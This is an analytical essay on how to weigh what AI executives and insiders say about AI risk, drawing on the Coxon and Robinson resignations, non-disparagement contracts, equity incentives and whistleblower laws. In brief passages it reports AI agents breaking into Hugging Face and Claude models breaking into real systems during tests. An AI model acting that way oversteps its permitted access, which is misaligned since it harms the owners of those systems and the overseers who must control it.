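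Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Huang's estimate of zero applies to 2030, while Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% has no date, so both could be nearly right. The sceptical and worried participants in the institute's project also agreed much more when they considered a longer period. Huang doesn't think AI is weak, either. He said in March 2024 that it might pass any human test within five years, and in September 2026 he led the push to rename it "super intelligence". He also concedes that AI carries risks and says that companies should stop if a product, or the company itself, seems out of control, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*.

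Huang and Amodei differ over who will make companies stop. Huang thinks customers, engineers and existing laws will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Huang told CNBC that the competition-law exemption Amodei has asked for was wholly unnecessary.

The events of 2026 offer mixed evidence on Huang's crux. OpenAI shelved a model that autumn though no law required it to, and Mark Zuckerberg says that Meta delayed its Muse technology for safety reasons. Huang would predict both. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when there was no product for customers to reject. Huang's advice not to release a product until you trust it would not have prevented that. So the strong version of his claim, that market pressure and existing tools are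 enough, looks doubtful, though the incident does not show that new laws would have worked better.

Amodei's crux is harder to test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to improve alignment. Nobody has tried a slowdown of that length, and Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to show much. He could make the claim easier to check by saying now what he expects researchers to achieve in that time, and what result would persuade him that waiting had not helped. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress supports his premise about speed, but it doesn't measure whether safeguards are keeping up.

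#### Standards, summaries and forecasts

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Huang rejects predictions of catastrophe as "not grounded on science". His own figure of zero did not come from a scientific model either, and he offered no measurement when he called fears of mass job losses complete nonsense. Perhaps he meant only that extinction by 2030 is very unlikely, which most forecasters would accept. If he meant zero literally, though, he holds his opponents' numbers to a higher standard than his own.

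Amodei's estimate is not a measurement either, but he makes hopeful predictions about as freely, such as his claim in the September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His standards may be loose, but they seem about as loose for his hopes as for his fears. A cynic could add that both kinds of prediction make his product sound powerful.

Neither man states the other's case well. In June 2025 Huang told reporters in Paris that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". Huang later claimed that companies asking for a slowdown want relief from existing laws. That is half right, because Amodei does want relief from competition law but has written that companies should remain open to lawsuits. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to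 North Korea. Huang would probably not accept that as a summary of his position, since he argues that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). It wasn't, at least across the software industry, although AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. He was right about the direction but too early, which is a reason to allow more time for his other forecasts, including the alarming ones. His forecast of expert-level AI by early 2027 already holds in some technical fields, but he and Huang have not agreed on a test that would settle it for the rest.

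Of the forecasts that bear directly on the danger, the one about dangerous agents is due soonest, but Amodei said that they "could" do the damage, so a year without such damage would not refute him. Amodei and Huang could turn the forecast into a bet. Suppose they bet on whether an AI agent acting against its developer's instructions will cause at least $10 billion of damage by 12 September 2027, and that Amodei thought this 20% likely and Huang 1%. If Huang staked $9 million against Amodei's $1 million, then by their own estimates Amodei would expect to gain $1 million and Huang $0.9 million, so both should want to accept. Either might refuse on his lawyers' advice, but he could still publish his probability.

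## Who speaks from inside an AI company and what it costs them

Few executives will bet on their beliefs, so outsiders often rely on current or former employees to report what a company believes, intends or does. The public hears from only a few of these employees, who may not be typical.

### From an opinion to a headline

Several things can keep an employee's worries about a company out of the news. People who disapprove of a company tend not to join it. Those who become worried later may stay and keep quiet, or leave under a contract that forbids them to criticise it. Some who are free to speak choose not to, and journalists ignore many of those who do.

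In the invented example below, two companies have very different staff but the same number of public critics.

| | Mostly content staff | Mostly worried staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Employees** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Worried about the company's conduct** | 100 | 800 |
| **Worried employees who leave** | 20 | 80 |
| **Leavers whose contracts let them criticise the company** | 20 | 20 |
| **Those who choose to do so** | 10 | 10 |
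| **Those whom the press reports** | 5 | 5 |

At the second company, valuable shares keep most of the worried people in their jobs, and most of those who leave have signed agreements not to criticise it. If the company cancelled those agreements and nothing else changed, the press would report 20 critics instead of five. Readers might think worry was spreading, although nobody had changed their mind. An anonymous staff survey run by an outsider would measure opinion much better than a count of critics.

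People who leave quietly may also have serious concerns. El Observador lists 11 departures accompanied by public criticism before Jacob Coxon's in September 2026, and separately lists Ilya Sutskever among those who did not give such criticism as a reason for leaving. But Sutskever had compiled the 52-page document on Altman's alleged lying, which his farewell message did not mention.

The press is selective too. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day, though Gizmodo was astonished by the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also notes that others had already said similar things. A critic's fame is therefore a poor guide to how much new information they have.

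### Contracts that bought silence

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), a Vox article from May 2024, revealed that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Futurism quotes Piper's estimate that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

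A secret agreement makes silence hard to interpret. William Saunders resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked why, according to *OpenAI exodus*. He might have had no complaint, or he might have signed an agreement he could not disclose. He later testified to the US Senate and compared the development of AI to the Titanic, so his silence did not mean he was content.

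Once the public knows about such agreements, people who are free to speak can say so, and each one who does gives slightly more reason to suspect that those who stay silent are not free to speak. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* records that Cullen O'Keefe, who had also left OpenAI, said he had no non-disparagement obligations to the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have restricted his right to criticise the company. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI. He expected his refusal to lose him equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI soon promised not to take vested equity from people who refused, but he didn't know that when he made his decision. Someone who wanted a career as a critic might also have refused, but few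 people would give up that much money for a career they might not get, so his refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said about OpenAI.

Altman apologised the day after the article appeared. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Vox then obtained company documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that contained the threat. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* takes the signatures as a sign that he did know. He may have been telling the truth, since chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, but then he had approved a serious threat to his staff without noticing it.

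Later that month OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes their complaint that OpenAI had used "hardball tactics" to stop people voicing concerns. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, even though the company had just dropped its most restrictive terms.

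Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too, in severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish, the co-founder who answered questions about this in July 2024, said the company had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He said some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention the agreements. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic did not deny offering confidential agreements, and that everyone who had signed one could now say so. The company would still honour agreements in which both sides had made promises.

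Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's because a person who refused to sign gave up a severance payment, not shares she had already earned. Anthropic began removing the clauses two weeks after Piper's article. That timing is consistent with both embarrassment about a routine clause and fear of being exposed next. In October 2024 the company added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause itself.

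Both companies can still enforce ordinary confidentiality, so a former employee may be free to call her company reckless but unable to publish the document that would prove it.

### Coxon's shares

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees must stay six months before any shares vest, so he gave up all his Anthropic equity, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If he had waited until November, he would have owned some shares at about the time the company went public. He could have published the same post then, so leaving when he did is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he wrote in the post.

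That evidence is weaker if he was already rich. Coxon previously worked at OpenAI and still holds shares in it. He has not disclosed how many, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Someone with $20 million of OpenAI shares would miss a few million dollars from Anthropic much less than someone with no savings.

Coxon told Axios, correctly, that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation, but he did own shares in OpenAI. If his warnings lead to a slowdown, those shares will probably lose value, so he was speaking against his own interest. But some critics believe that such warnings advertise the whole industry, in which case he may have made himself richer. Those critics should give more weight to his OpenAI shares than to the Anthropic shares he gave up.

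The political scientist Rob Reich questioned Coxon about this at Stanford on 9 November. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" but said he liked money and would donate it if he thought this would change anything. After people mocked him online, he pledged to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) notes that he did not say which ones. The pledge is weak evidence of what he thought in September, because the ridicule had given him a new reason to make it. Outsiders can check whether he keeps it once he can sell the shares, possibly in 2027 if OpenAI goes public then.

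### Other gains and losses from leaving

Former employees can gain from criticism in other ways. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's safety culture when he left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within two weeks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published a long essay predicting very powerful AI within a few years, then started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Publishers may also offer critics book deals, and they probably expect an alarming book to outsell a balanced one.

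These opportunities do not show that the critics were insincere. Leike had worked on AI safety for years, and Anthropic was an obvious place to continue. But a former employee who now works for a competitor is not an independent source on his old employer. Neither is one who praises his old employer because he hopes to return. Coxon told the Stanford audience that he was unsure whether he had been right to leave and might go back to an AI company, which gives him some reason not to offend his old colleagues.

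### The shares of those who stay

Anthropic's about 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity when the company went public, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, a misleading figure because the earliest employees own so much more than the rest. Still, estimates from Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares, suggest that more than half of the staff had over $10 million. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that about 5,100 had over $1 million.

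If an employee's public criticism lowered the share price by 1%, she and her colleagues would lose an average of about $440,000 each on paper, and some of them might blame her. She could also lose her job and any unvested shares.

Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes how slowly employees can sell their shares. They could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. To sell the rest, most employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, often at least 60 days ahead. An employee who sells as much as she can at both points will still have 55% of her holding tied to the share price for longer.

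Even an employee who gives their shares to charity has a reason to worry about the share price. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company will add three shares for each one. If one of them pledges $5 million of shares, charities will receive $20 million, and a 10% fall in the share price would then cost the charities $2 million.

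Anthropic has had very few departures. According to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that people could see how fast the company was growing and knew what leaving would cost them. The low departure rate is therefore weak evidence that staff approve of how the company behaves. More people could leave after the company goes public, because those who have sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign. If many people leave Anthropic in 2027 and criticise it, they may have already been worried while they worked there.

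Besides money, some people stay silent out of loyalty to their colleagues, or because they think they can do more good in meetings than in newspapers. Others fear that frequent warnings will stop people listening when the danger is most urgent. An employee can speak publicly about danger without much risk if she agrees with her chief executive. Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic after estimating the risk of extinction at above 10%, but Amodei's estimate is at least that high. If Hubinger had said that Amodei was mismanaging the risk and kept his job, that would be much stronger evidence of what Anthropic tolerates.

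### When nearly everyone signs

Individual critics may not represent their colleagues, and mass statements seem to solve that problem. After OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft.

Almost everyone was willing to sign the letter, but people could have had several reasons. Many no doubt trusted Altman. Employees also owned shares, and investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy some of them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Without Altman, the sale was in doubt and the company might have collapsed. Even employees who distrusted him could have signed to protect their savings and jobs.

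Sutskever is the clearest example. He had voted to remove Altman, yet three days later he signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the board's decision, though he still knew what he had written in his 52-page document. Since even he signed, a signature doesn't show whether an ordinary employee trusted Altman.

Social pressure probably added names too. Business Insider reported that long-serving employees with a lot of equity drafted the letter and called colleagues late at night to ask them to sign. Once most people have signed, refusing is conspicuous. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of employees who trusted Altman would sign under that pressure, and 85% of those who distrusted him. A signature would then be only about 1.12 times as likely from someone who trusted him, while a refusal would be three times as likely from someone who distrusted him. The few dozen people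 who did not sign may therefore have revealed more about their opinions than the hundreds who did, although some of them may have been on holiday.

The threat to leave was also easy to make, because Microsoft had offered to hire the staff and match their pay. Nobody had to carry it out, since Altman returned within days. By August 2024, according to Kokotajlo, about half of the OpenAI staff who worked on long-term AI safety had left. He is a critic of the company and the count is his own, but if it is roughly right, the near-unanimous letter was poor evidence of how content those researchers were.

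In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the United States to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. Unlike the 2023 letter's request, a slowdown could reduce the value of the signatories' shares, so signing this letter is better evidence of belief. But El Observador reports that five of Anthropic's founders signed it. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her bosses, and took less risk than someone whose employer opposed a slowdown would have. A breakdown of the signatures by company would therefore be more informative than the total.

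### Statements the company has seen first

Joe Carlsmith, who now works on Claude's character, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. In his post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he disclosed that he had shown it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but said that he spoke only for himself.

He also described the publishing terms he had negotiated. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear he does not speak for the company, and he keeps its communications staff informally updated. He acknowledged that social pressure, confidential information and lack of time might still limit what he wrote, and said he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

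When a company reviews its employees' posts before publication, it can distort what the public hears even if nobody lies. Suppose a company's staff are evenly divided, and its communications department approves 90% of favourable posts but only 30% of critical ones. Readers will see three favourable posts for every critical one. They should therefore discount praise that the company has reviewed, but the review gives them no reason to discount criticism.

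Carlsmith wrote in his post that Anthropic had "a serious chance" of causing or helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thought a wiser world would not yet allow any company, including Anthropic, to try. He also criticised the company's past use of secret non-disparagement agreements. If a communications department had been able to block the post and had wanted only to reassure readers, it would not have allowed these criticisms.

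However, Carlsmith's terms did not require approval for a post like this one, and he had not yet started the job. Objecting would have risked losing a well-known recruit, and the post made Anthropic look tolerant. The post is good evidence of what he thought, partly because he had written similar things for years, but only slight evidence of how Anthropic treats criticism from people who already depend on it. His disclosure is useful mainly because most authors don't make one, and without it readers can't tell whether a company has reviewed a statement.

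A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity, since he might one day have to conclude that more training was unsafe. Carlsmith had said in the post that he would arrange his finances so he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value, but accepted that some risk of bias remained. Another Anthropic employee replied that his own shares did not affect his decisions much. He may be right, but the debaters who persuaded themselves in 15 minutes would probably also have said they were not much influenced.

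### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws make it less risky to speak out by forbidding employers to punish people for certain reports. The table compares California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, with the European Union's rules and a bill that US senators introduced in May 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
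|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can report** | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Employees and contractors |
| **What they can report** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including reasonable suspicions | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal the technology |
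| **To whom** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and investigators inside the company | The employer or public authorities; the public only under certain conditions | Federal authorities, Congress, or managers and investigators inside the company |

In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" means only harm on the scale that Anthropic later copied into its draft bill, and only from particular dangers such as a model escaping its developer's control. The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its response.

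None of these laws protects the mere opinion that a company's leaders are insincere. Coxon's resignation post would probably have failed every one of SB 53's tests. He trained models and does not seem to have been responsible for assessing their risks. He wrote to the public, not to the attorney general, and described a general danger. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed no non-public wrongdoing. That description is fair, but a person can give useful evidence about what his colleagues believe without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

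The European rules allow more public speech. A worker can go to the press if she has already reported a breach and the authorities have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent or obvious danger. But she still has to be reporting a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so she could report evidence that a company had skipped an assessment, but not a suspicion that its chief executive didn't care about the results.

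An employee who reports a company's intentions can get protection if she can connect them to a false statement. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a company says it will follow its published safety plan, and a safety researcher finds a message showing that an executive had already decided to ignore it. She could report that the company had broken the law, using the message as evidence.

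Anthropic's share sale has given its employees another way to report wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, whatever their job. An Anthropic salesperson with evidence that the company had lied in its prospectus about how it tests its models could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales. If the company fired her for it, she could seek reinstatement and back pay, but the law would not compensate her if her report caused her shares to lose value.

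## How much insiders know of their employer's intentions

An employee who gives up shares or risks her job by speaking gives outsiders a reason to think she is honest. She can still be wrong about what her employer intends, because few employees attend the meetings where executives decide this.

### What an insider can see

An insider's account usually mixes four kinds of statement, and each needs a different kind of access.

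| What the insider reports | What access she needs | How an outsider might check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Events she witnessed**, such as a skipped safety test | She was there, or saw the documents. | Ask for a date, a document or a second witness. |
| **Views that colleagues stated** | She talked with people of different ranks and in different teams. | Ask the colleagues, or survey the staff anonymously. |
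| **Leaders' motives**, which she infers | She heard them reason in private, or watched them choose when their aims conflicted. | See which explanation best fits their decisions and any messages that a court makes public. |
| **What the company will do**, which she forecasts | She knows its plans, its finances and how its leaders act under pressure. | Wait, provided she named a definite event and a date. |

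An insider can combine an observation and a guess in one sentence. Suppose an engineer says her company skipped a test to beat Google. She may have seen the test disappear from the schedule, but the reason is a guess unless she heard the managers discuss it. They might have thought another test covered the same danger. If someone later leaks the schedule, readers will tend to believe her whole claim, though the schedule confirms only that the test was dropped.

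### Coxon's thread

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of 8 September 2026 mixes all of these with moral judgements. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* adds that he moved to safety research a week before he resigned. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces all seven posts in Turkish.

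| Post | What Coxon wrote | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | He has resigned. Neither company is acting responsibly, and both are racing to build superintelligence that improves itself. | An event, then a judgement of the companies' conduct |
| **2** | AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. | A forecast about the technology |
| **3** | The people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is not a marketing stunt, and many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. | Colleagues' stated views, and an inference about motive |
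| **4** | Many people at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes. People at Anthropic have, but think that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. | Colleagues' stated views, and an inference about motive |
| **5** | Entering the race is an arrogant gamble that no private company should take. | A moral judgement |
| **6** | American companies could now agree on a slower pace, but preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models. | A forecast about politics |
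| **7** | Other researchers should consider demanding different conditions. | An appeal |

Apart from his own resignation, Coxon reported no events that the public didn't already know about. David Sacks asked what he had brought forward, and *Follow the Power*, in the newsletter amuseonx, complains that journalists treated a forecast as a disclosure. These criticisms are fair as far as events go. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he was repeating in public what researchers discuss privately. Those private discussions are also evidence, and he was well placed to hear them.

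When he said the fear is no marketing stunt, he claimed both that the people building AI are really afraid and that their companies don't use the fear to sell things. He could learn the first by talking to those people. He was in a much worse position to know the second, because pretraining researchers don't normally plan publicity.

Indulgexpress quotes Coxon's remark that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If this is true, it counts against the advertising hypothesis more than his denial does, since a company that sold its products through fear would want its executives to sound more frightened in public. But Coxon named nobody and did not say how many executives he had heard. He also grouped them with senior researchers, whom someone in his job would probably meet more often. Researchers' private remarks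 mostly reflect their own views, so they are not as good evidence of a company's intentions as a chief executive's would be.

Amodei provided a possible example a few days later. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that he told CNN he used to give a single probability of disaster but now finds describing different paths more illuminating. He said the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right path. Suppose, with invented figures, that he puts the chance of disaster at 3% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one, and thinks the world is 60% likely to take the right one. His overall estimate is then 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 40%, or about 18%, which is within the range he has given elsewhere. A viewer who remembered only the right path would think he was far less worried. Amodei may sincerely prefer to talk about paths because people can choose between them, but he still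 sounded less worried than the estimates he has given elsewhere would suggest.

Coxon was more reassuring about what Anthropic had done so far. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, and when *WIRED* asked whether it was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet," according to amuseonx. These answers are hard to reconcile with his opening post unless he meant, as his fifth post suggests, that joining the race is irresponsible however careful a company is.

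An employee's report that he has seen nothing wrong should be more reassuring the more likely he was to notice a problem. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is cutting corners. If a pretraining researcher would notice this one time in five, his honest report that he has seen nothing should lower the estimate only to 35%. If the head of safety testing would notice it four times in five, the same report from him should lower the estimate to 12%.

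Anthropic disclosed more about its failures than Coxon did. The Free Press Journal notes that, in the week he resigned, the company disclosed a fourth case in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

He may also have described his own campaign inaccurately. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises a report by the publication Pirate Wires that a communications firm had worked with him on media appearances. When a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with third parties, he replied, "Not at all." He may have thought the host was asking who was behind his resignation, since he says he made that decision alone and sought advice afterwards. If he knowingly misled viewers, outsiders should trust him less about anything only he witnessed. That would matter less for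 his claims about his colleagues' fears, because some of them spoke for themselves.

### What his colleagues' agreement adds

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that, in the same reply, he wrote that Anthropic was doing what it could but still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. That admission is more informative than his estimate of the risk because it describes work he leads. A manager would not volunteer it to protect his reputation, but might do so to get a bigger team.

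Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a thread the same week that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the more concerned employees tend to have more influence over what the company does. But a safety researcher mostly talks to people interested in safety, and properly checking his claim would require an anonymous survey that recorded rank. Seniority also might not be the cause of the concern. People who joined Anthropic when it was small are more likely to be senior now, and may have been more likely to join because they were worried.

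Coxon said that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, and each colleague who replies "I believe it" adds evidence that they do. But the colleagues rely on much the same tests, papers and conversations to judge whether AI really could kill everyone, so three replies are little more evidence of the danger itself than one.

Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim preposterous and treats Coxon as someone whose exposure to the industry has distorted his judgment. Even if Hamiel is right about the danger, Coxon's description of his colleagues could still be accurate. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but finds him plausible as a first-hand witness to how people think at two leading companies.

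The people who replied were not a random sample. Anthropic had thousands of employees, and one who found the thread silly had little to gain by saying so to an audience of more than 100 million. Some observers also counted too many current employees among those who agreed. Lichtenberg lists Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as an Anthropic safety researcher, and *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), counts him among people still employed at the companies. Benton knew Anthropic well. But he had already left for METR in late August, and had been Coxon's teammate on the British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Hindustan Times.

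Agreement between a former employee and a current one is more convincing if their interests conflict. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, while Hubinger still depended on the company. If alarm hurts Anthropic, Hubinger spoke against his own interest. Critics who think alarm promotes Anthropic can say he had a reason to raise it too, but it's hard to see how saying there is no plan would attract customers.

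Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he agreed about the danger, not the remedy. As paddo points out, Coxon's thread raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while the essay Amodei had just published ruled out a halt. Amodei also told CNN that if the industry went too slowly, the wrong people would be in charge of the technology. That is close to the reasoning Coxon had attributed to Anthropic in his fourth post, so on this point the chief executive confirmed a junior employee's account of the company's thinking.

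There is less support for Coxon's claim that many people at OpenAI had failed to take in the stakes. Two days before the thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called the race towards self-improving AI risky and supported both voluntary slowing and binding rules, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Both seem to have taken in the stakes, but two examples can't refute a claim about many people there.

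### Robinson and OpenAI

David Robinson had better access than Coxon to the practices he criticised. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is too risky to release. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* describes his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026.

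Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports his view that Silicon Valley lacks experience with technologies in which human error can be disastrous.

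OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage and secure. He said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its security and monitoring.

Most of what the two men said can be true at once, because a company can respond firmly to the problems it finds and still find too many of them late. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay because of faults found in its own tests, as we would expect from Pusateri's answer. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the kind of failure Robinson expects from trial and error. Their accounts conflict on whether OpenAI's models had already become more capable than the company could manage. The July break-in supports Robinson on that, although Pusateri was describing what the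 company was working towards.

Robinson's job should have shown him how often a safety report delayed a launch, how often testers ran out of time, and whether executives ever set a launch date before seeing the results. No document could prove that a culture is broken, but these facts bear on it. A list of them for the 12 launches would be more useful to outsiders than his overall verdict, and OpenAI could answer it point by point.

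Robinson's criticism of the system extended to work he had helped to do, which makes his account somewhat more believable, though someone who expects a disaster may also want to be seen leaving before it happens. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak out was his own. A week later he repeated on NPR that the culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). The interview publicised his account further but did not add a second witness.

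Pusateri is also an insider, but spokespeople usually learn about a decision from the people who made it and repeat what those people have approved. His statement is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted the public to think, but weaker evidence of how they weigh safety against a launch date.

At about the same time, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. A company might dismiss researchers either to punish dissent or to protect its secrets, so the dismissals support neither Robinson nor Pusateri until outsiders know what the researchers did.

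### An insider who defends the company

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended the company's February 2026 decision to drop its unconditional promise to pause. He took part of the responsibility for the change.

Karnofsky knows better than anyone what he argued for and why. Like the debaters who persuaded themselves, though, he may not see what shaped his opinion. Taking responsibility makes his account more believable, because someone inventing an excuse for his employer could have blamed its competitors and left himself out. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he had promoted "if-then commitments", under which companies promise in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Defending the change exposed him to the complaint that he was abandoning his own idea.

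He also has unusually strong reasons to defend Anthropic because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The marriage probably also means he knows more about the leaders' thinking than most employees do.

Karnofsky could honestly explain why he supported Anthropic's policy change and still mislead outsiders about the company's reasons. This could happen if he supported the change because he thought the old promise did little for safety, while another executive supported it because a pause could cost billions. To learn more about the company's reasons, outsiders would need accounts from others who approved the change, or a later case in which safety and revenue conflicted under the new policy.

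### Claims that travel second hand

Many people who discuss an AI company's intentions rely on claims from somebody who has "talked to people there". People who work on AI policy exchange such claims all the time, because knowing a company's intentions helps them predict and influence what it does.

These claims can be unreliable even if nobody is lying. Suppose a campaigner says that the leaders of an AI company privately agree with her about a bill. She probably spoke to the employees who were most willing to meet her, who are also the most likely to agree with her. They may have been polite, or mentioned only the opinions she would like. She wants a powerful ally, so she remembers the encouraging remarks. Repeating them also shows that she has good contacts, and may stop her friends from attacking a company she hopes to persuade.

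A campaigner who says the company disagrees with her has less to gain than one who says it agrees, because failing to persuade powerful people is not impressive. She may still be biased, since she might mistake one hostile manager for the whole company after a quarrel, and she may raise more money if her supporters think they face an enemy. On balance, claims of agreement deserve more suspicion, especially when the institution is powerful.

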